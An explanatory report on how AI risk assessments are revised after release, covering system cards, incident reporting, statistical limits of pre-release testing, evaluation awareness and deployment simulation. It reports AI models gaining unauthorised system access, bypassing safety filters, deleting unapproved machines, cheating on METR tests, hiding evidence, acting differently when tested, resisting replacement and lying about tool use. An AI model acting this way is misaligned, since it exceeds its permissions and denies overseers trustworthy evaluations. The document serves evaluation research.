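# Revising AI risk assessments after a model is released

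## What a risk assessment says at release, and what evidence comes later

A risk assessment of an AI model is a stated judgement of how likely the model is to cause given harms and how bad those harms would be, together with the evidence for that judgement. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually publish one when they release a model. They base it on pre-release tests, meaning any evaluations that they or invited outsiders run before the model is open to general use. After release, other evidence comes from complaints, the developer's usage records, incident databases, investigations, controlled trials and court cases. Some of this evidence fits the published judgement, but when it doesn't, someone has to decide how far to revise the judgement.

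### What developers publish

The main document at release is the system card, in which the developer reports its tests, the model's known faults and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from weapons knowledge to scores on office tasks. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the adoption of such documents as uneven and add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a system. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares how transparent and checkable the cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but does not assess the models themselves.

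A risk report is a periodic assessment of the overall risk from all of a developer's models, including any that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the current version of the company's policy on catastrophic risks, and Anthropic expected to publish a new one every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the company describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and how they behave, what protections exist, and how high it thinks the remaining risk is. In February it rated both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk that they help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from AI automating research to a dangerous degree "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapon low with substantial uncertainty. Between risk reports, Anthropic states in each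 system card whether the new model changes the latest overall judgement.

The claims in these documents vary widely in precision. In the September card, Anthropic made a threshold judgment that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It also reported that the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored internally. It declared a test of running influence campaigns inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the GPT-5.6 Sol model would break the company's harassment policy.

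Anyone can check whether a forecast like that turned out to be wrong. A rating of "very low" is harder to disprove because no number of bad events obviously contradicts it, so outsiders have mostly had to ask whether the evidence supports it. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). That rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A poorly supported rating may still be right, but later evidence matters more in judging it.

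### The parts of an estimate

OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short explainer from the intergovernmental economic organisation, treats risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. An explosion at a chemical plant is a bigger risk if people live all around the plant. Safety engineers use much the same definition. For the purpose of correcting an estimate it is too coarse, because "how probable" lumps together several things that quite different evidence bears on. It helps to split the estimate into five parts:

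- capability, or what the model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out;
- tendency, or what the model does in ordinary use, and how often;
- safeguards, or what share of harmful attempts the filters, permission checks and human reviewers stop;
- exposure, or the amount of use in which a failure could occur, and the settings of that use;
- severity, or how bad the result is when a failure gets through.

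OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 already separates several of these. OpenAI found that the two stronger models in the family could find software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves (capability). It also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than the previous model did (tendency). It graded this behaviour for severity from 0 to 4, with level 3 for acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case at OpenAI, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work.

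An invented example, loosely modelled on that fault, shows how the parts move separately. A company releases a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself. One risk on the company's list is that the agent deletes work its user wanted to keep. The company estimates that the agent will attempt this in 10 of every 100,000 sessions, that a confirmation prompt will stop 80% of the attempts, that customers will run a million sessions a month, and that each deletion will cost half a day of work. The expected loss is then

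1,000,000 sessions × 10/100,000 attempts × 0.2 not stopped × 0.5 days = 10 working days a month.

After users complain, the company searches its stored session records and finds 15 attempts per 100,000 sessions. Correcting the tendency raises the expected loss to 15 working days a month. Outside researchers see people click through the confirmation prompt without reading it, so that it stops only 40% of attempts. Correcting the safeguards raises the loss to 45 days. Usage figures show ten million sessions a month, because firms have begun to run the agent overnight, and correcting the exposure raises the loss to 450 days. Finally, an investigator looks into a deletion at a small clinic that kept no backups, the company surveys its other affected customers, and the average loss turns out to be two days. Correcting the severity brings the total to 1,800 days a month, 180 times the figure at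 release, although only the first and smallest of the four corrections concerned the model's own behaviour.

Capability determines which harms belong on the list, so it does not appear in the sum itself. Suppose the pre-release tests suggested that the agent couldn't use a login key left on one machine to enter another. A university team then gives it better tools and more time, and it does so. The earlier failures showed only that those particular tests had not brought out the ability, and a single success is enough to show that the agent has it. The company now needs a second calculation for break-ins, with its own rates and costs.

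Multiplying the parts is a simplification because it treats them as independent, and they often aren't. Overnight use, for example, increases exposure and also removes the person who would have answered the prompt. For catastrophic risks, nobody has a trustworthy rate to multiply, which is presumably why developers describe those risks in words. Even then, one part of the assessment can be wrong while the others hold. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

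### The order in which evidence arrives

Within hours of a release, people post jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and examples of odd behaviour. This evidence comes quickly because anyone with an account can produce it. It can show that a safeguard can be broken or that a behaviour exists, but not how common the behaviour is. Developers also find their own errors quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 11 June it added a changelog to their *System Card* (2026), correcting some figure labels and the description of one safeguard.

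Over the following weeks, the same complaints start to recur and outside testers finish their first studies. An early report is an account of a model's behaviour from users, researchers or journalists in the first days and weeks after release. Developers also keep testing. On 3 August, 25 days after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI added a description of attacks on the models by GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses.

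Investigations and controlled trials take months, and court cases can take longer. Some events sit in the records for months before anyone looks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during a cybersecurity test, because an outside contractor's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to a letter that members of Congress sent to the company, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest case dated from April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began to search its old test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and reported the cases on 30 July. In its August risk report, it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed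 the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. On 31 August it was still analysing what had happened, so it had changed the rating before finishing the investigation. That seems reasonable, because the change expressed doubt more than a new finding.

Misuse can be just as slow to surface. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers cases going back to December 2025. For each case, the company tried to estimate uplift, which is how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. That estimate requires knowing what the attackers did, so nobody can make it from a jailbreak posted on launch day.

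The system being assessed also keeps changing after release. The announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page include restored access to Fable 5, an update to its biology safeguards so that they block fewer harmless requests, and then versions 5.1 and 5.2. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat product, the safety instructions there improved how the model handled harmful requests. A complaint from June and a test from September may therefore concern different systems with the same name, so anyone comparing them needs to know which version, instructions and safeguards were in use on each date.

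### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Much of the later evidence consists of reports that something went wrong, all loosely called "incidents". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, legal or human rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD counts near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards.

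In the coding agent example, the clinic's lost files are an incident. If the agent tries to delete the files and the prompt stops it, that is a near miss. If the company learns that a bug sometimes keeps the prompt from appearing, but the bug has not yet led to a deletion, it has found a hazard that is not a near miss.

Perset and Aranda reserve the term "serious incident" for outcomes such as a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and they let each country decide where the threshold for seriousness lies. They also say that many small incidents may add up to a serious one. This matters for a product with millions of users, where each failure may look minor on its own.

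Near misses are useful for correcting a risk estimate because they can reveal a harmful tendency before anyone gets hurt. Whether people learn of them depends on how the reporting system works. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats how far a risk must have materialised to be reportable as a design choice. A register that accepts only actual harms will list fewer incidents than one that also accepts near misses, even if the models they cover are equally safe.

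### NIST's account of monitoring after release

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe how organisations monitor AI systems after release in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They begin with the limits of pre-release tests, which mostly take place in controlled settings and cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They give three reasons to monitor after release: to confirm that a system works reliably and as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift in its behaviour, and to spot unexpected consequences when people use it in new or changing settings. They sort monitoring into six categories, and the last column here applies each one to the invented coding agent.

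| Category | The question it answers | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How often it deletes the wrong files |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and stalled sessions |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether users read the confirmation prompt |
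| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Jailbreaks and stolen login keys |
| Compliance | Does the system meet the relevant laws and rules? | Its handling of the clinic's patient data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Effects on programmers' skills and jobs |

The categories come from three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, and from a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same groups. The remarks and excerpts are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but much weaker evidence of which kinds of monitoring work. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly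 to monitor and how." Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them.

Rao and colleagues have no separate category for exposure. They exclude measures of how widely people adopt AI because their subject is the system itself. That limit is sensible for a monitoring guide, but anyone revising a risk estimate has to get adoption figures elsewhere, usually from the developer.

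### The dispute over learning by release

Much of the evidence about a model's risks comes only after release, so it matters whether developers may rely on release to produce it. OpenAI practices what it calls "iterative deployment", starting with conservative safeguards and adjusting them as it learns from real-world use. Some developers go further and argue that release is a necessary way to learn, because no laboratory can imitate millions of people using a model for their own purposes. Critics respond that this amounts to testing products on the public.

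## What tests before release can and cannot show

That dispute depends partly on how much a developer can learn before release. A pre-release test is a small sample of a model's behaviour under conditions the testers chose. Running more tests reduces some errors but not others, so it matters which kind a published result might contain.

### Rare failures

Suppose the company with the coding agent runs 10,000 test sessions and the agent never tries to delete the wrong files. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that 10,000 sessions happened to miss it. Let p be the chance of a failure in one session. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean result reasonably well, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

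(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because at any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. After 10,000 sessions without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, a company would need three billion tests without a failure.

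The bound is a worst plausible case and shouldn't serve as a best guess. Drug regulators face the same problem when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it can overestimate the frequency of an unseen side effect. The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure and that the tests resemble real use and are independent. Ten thousand variations on fifty scenarios are not independent, so they support a much weaker conclusion than ten thousand separate scenarios.

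Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These percentages don't apply to commercial products, which are larger models with filters around them, but a developer that asks each question only once can miss the same kind of failure.

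Sampling every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They altered the model's internal activity so that it often gave harmful answers, sampled from this unsafe version, and then discounted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which developers have but outside testers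 of commercial models usually lack.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Even a good estimate for each test question doesn't show what will happen when users send far more questions than the developer tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour in a randomly sampled answer. A query that the model refuses when tested may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the more queries people send, the higher the largest probability among them will be.

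Jones and colleagues found that this worsening is regular enough to extrapolate. They measure the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny values. For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Then they extend the line to the share that matters after release, such as the top 1 in 100,000.

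As a made-up example, suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tenfold step in queries halves the number of zeros, from eight to four. If the line is straight, each further tenfold step halves it again, so the probability should be 1 in 100 for the top 1 in 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 for the top 1 in 100,000. A developer who ran 1,000 test queries would probably have seen no failures, but should expect that among 100,000 user queries there will be one that elicits a failure in a tenth of tries.

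To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared them with the results for much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings for the single worst query, 72% did. Underestimates, which are the worse error for safety, occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

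Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This is quick to compute, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues designed their method partly to remove this limitation. The remaining assumptions are harder to remove. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the queries after release, but real attackers change their wording when something works. Ten data points must also represent the extreme end of the distribution. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. They expect the line to hold beyond that range, but checking would have required generating millions or billions of queries.

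A newer method, RareTrap, needs no access to the model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those a very long one, and a tenth of those an endless one, the probability of an endless answer is 1 in 1,000. Each step takes few tests to measure. As few as 200 tests sufficed for each model, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far the method has measured only answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. It also generates its prompts mathematically, and Eshra and colleagues warn that its probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use. The probabilities changed substantially when they changed the source of the prompts.

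### Uses that nobody tested

These calculations apply only to the kind of use that the testers sampled. If they never ran the coding agent unattended overnight, 10,000 daytime sessions without a problem put no upper limit on how often problems occur at night. To cover real use, testers must guess what people will do with a model, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature. What a model can do also depends on the prompts, tools and other software around it, but most tests examine the model by itself. Many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products.

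Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change how often a model answers it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B answered one question, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, harmfully about once in eight million tries. It answered the worst rewording harmfully in 28% of tries. A developer that had tested only the original would have underestimated the rate for that rewording by a factor of about two million, even though the user wanted the same thing in both cases.

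The best remedy is to take test questions from real use, either through a small trial or by replaying past conversations. This works for ordinary, existing uses, and less well for uses that only become possible with the new model. Developers also run automated searches for inputs that make a model fail. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss common ones of a type it didn't target.

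### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

Testers can also choose the right task and still underestimate a model if they do too little elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most it can do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than its later users will have. A failed test therefore sets only a lower limit on the model's ability, and users may get more out of the same model after release.

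Tests can miss a dangerous ability simply because testers make fewer attempts than attackers. Suppose a model gives working instructions for something dangerous once in 1,000 tries. A tester who tries ten times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing, while an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker still has to recognise the working answer among thousands of others, and a developer may notice so many attempts, but neither obstacle changes what the model is able to do.

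To reduce this error, OpenAI plots the results in its GPT-5.6 card against how much the model reasons. If a curve is still climbing at the highest setting, the last score is not the model's limit. Outside testers also need good access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the model in OpenAI's coding software.

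A model might also underperform on tests on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely for GPT-5. But even with full access to a model, testers can't try tools that haven't been built yet, so a finding that a model can't do something should include the date and a list of the tools the testers used.

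### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It biases a result only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 real tasks, recognises 80% of its tests, and never misbehaves in a test it has recognised, the testers will measure 2 failures per 1,000, a fifth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

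Tests can make a model look safer than it is, which is the kind of error most researchers worry about. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models resist replacement by a better model. Some of them seemed to notice what the questions were about and adjusted their answers, so the measured bias may be too low. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried a more direct experiment on a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. When one added line described the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

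*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a bias in the opposite direction. It examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the test's objective had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated objective was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, a model that believes a test is about persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

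The two experiments may be compatible. In the extra line, peralice told Fable 5.2 both that there was a benchmark and what it measured, which may have hinted at the objective. If so, the direction of the bias depends on what the model infers the testers want, and raising every measured failure rate would sometimes be a mistake. It is also unclear what "aware" means. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness in open models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A developer who reports that a model has low awareness needs to specify the measure.

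Making tests more realistic should help, up to a point. In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe a study of 19 alignment tests (which look for bad behaviour) and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. The UK's AI Security Institute compares its test scenarios with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the tests involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, which a model could reasonably find suspicious.

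Developers can instead measure how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, by running the same task with and without a hint or by comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers how often the model seemed aware of a test but has little on how much, or in which direction, this changed its behaviour. The complaint is fair. In the example above, the 80% recognition rate could be used to correct the estimate only because the example also specified what the model did after recognising a test.

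### Scores at the ceiling

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates them. OpenAI tests its models against known prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a tool's output to take over the model. On the version for connectors (links to outside services), GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.998. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000, so the test can't show which of the two resists such attacks better. On a version with stronger attacks, through search results and function calls, Sol scored 0.910. Its perfect score was correct for the attacks in the first test but didn't show that prompt injection was solved.

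Scores can also stop being informative well below the maximum. OpenAI thinks HealthBench, a test of medical answers, is nearing a "noise ceiling", where random variation hides real differences between models. After adjustment for length, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on it (57.7 and 57.0). But on HealthBench Professional, a test of work for clinicians, GPT-5 scored 46.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5.

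When OpenAI's standard tests of forbidden content became too easy to distinguish between its models, it built harder ones from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The new tests distinguish between models again, but OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent average use, so multiplying those rates by the number of conversations wouldn't predict harm.

Testers also have to keep replacing their tests as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measure of software ability took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that METR must build more tasks as capabilities advance. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still said the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

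### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test result sometimes depends mostly on how the testers count. METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

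| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because METR had few informative long tasks to begin with, and leaving out the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

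None of the three ways of counting is clearly right. A model that copies the answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats skill at breaking tests as skill at writing software. METR considers none of the figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The cheating was of little use in estimating how long a task Sol could complete, but it was good evidence of Sol's tendency to break rules, which is a separate part of the risk estimate.

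Publishing all the figures, as METR did, is better than choosing one. Testers also need to read what the model did, although that can mislead them too. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had reported.

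### The case for testing before release

Developers have no acceptable alternative to testing for the gravest harms before release. A company can count deleted files after release and fix the fault, but it can't wait for an outbreak to find out whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Tests also let researchers do things that real use doesn't allow, such as switching off the safeguards to see how the model behaves without them, repeating one task hundreds of times, or changing a single sentence, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

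Most of these problems cast more doubt on clean results than on failures. A clean result may mean that the test was too small, too easy or too obviously a test. A failure can also be an artefact, as OpenAI's results suggest, but it at least shows that the model can behave that way and gives the developer something specific to watch for. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that the model went beyond its users' intentions more often than its predecessor did, and users' reports of deleted files later supported this.

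METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. In METR's view, this suggests that OpenAI would also have detected more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR accepts that if a future model shows far fewer faults, it may have become safer or may have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents at OpenAI, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

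## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

Before releasing a new model, a company that already runs a chatbot can have the model answer messages from some of its past conversations with users and count the bad replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Because real users wrote the messages, testers don't have to guess what people will ask, and the model has little reason to suspect a test. The count is also a forecast that the company can check after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked such forecasts for several of OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

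### The five steps

1. From recent conversations with the current model, the researchers pick user messages at random. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, settle the instructions for an automated grader of each kind, and count the replies that the graders flag. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
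5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, longer continuations did not noticeably improve the estimates.

To measure the error of a forecast, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the forecast is 20 bad replies per 100,000, the error is a factor of 2 whether the real rate is 40 or 10. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. A ratio suits rare failures because a difference of 20 per 100,000 matters little when the real rate is 300 per 100,000 but a lot when it is 1. The ratio can't be calculated when a grader finds no cases, so the researchers add half a case to each count. No cases in 200,000 replies then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

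### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 was the starting point, which left three releases to forecast. The study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

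The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective because the team already had the outcomes. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its main forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

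Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One is Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's harder test of forbidden content, which is built from past failures and covers nine of the categories. The other is to assume that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine shared categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), while Challenging Prompts got 7 right (54%), which is about chance. For example, the rate of praise or help for extremists rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rise, although only to 1.3. Challenging Prompts showed no change because neither model failed any of its extremism questions. The simulation got the direction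 wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The high correlation is less impressive because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the study's appendix give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes.

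The team's main statistical test led to the same conclusion. It scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, and the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rate was already a good forecast, and that the simulation has some fixed bias, which adds the most error when the rate has changed little. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

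The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
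| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The overall score depends heavily on a few common categories. The total would have favoured the simulation if the category for made-up facts were excluded, but the simulation would have looked much worse without its excellent forecast for lying about tools. So the test doesn't show that the method is useless. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, so they can't know which forecasts to prefer to the old rate. The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were also all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates.

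There is limited evidence that simulation predicts failure rates better than Challenging Prompts. Simulation was better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this result as confirmatory because it corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts of 6 March, the only ones the team made before release, the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

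### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT over the period. Their automated audit found the behaviour in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI would have known about it had the audit been run before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and they found it in hindsight.

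The forecast for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 was the worst of all. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a large fall from GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of 3 instead of 21.

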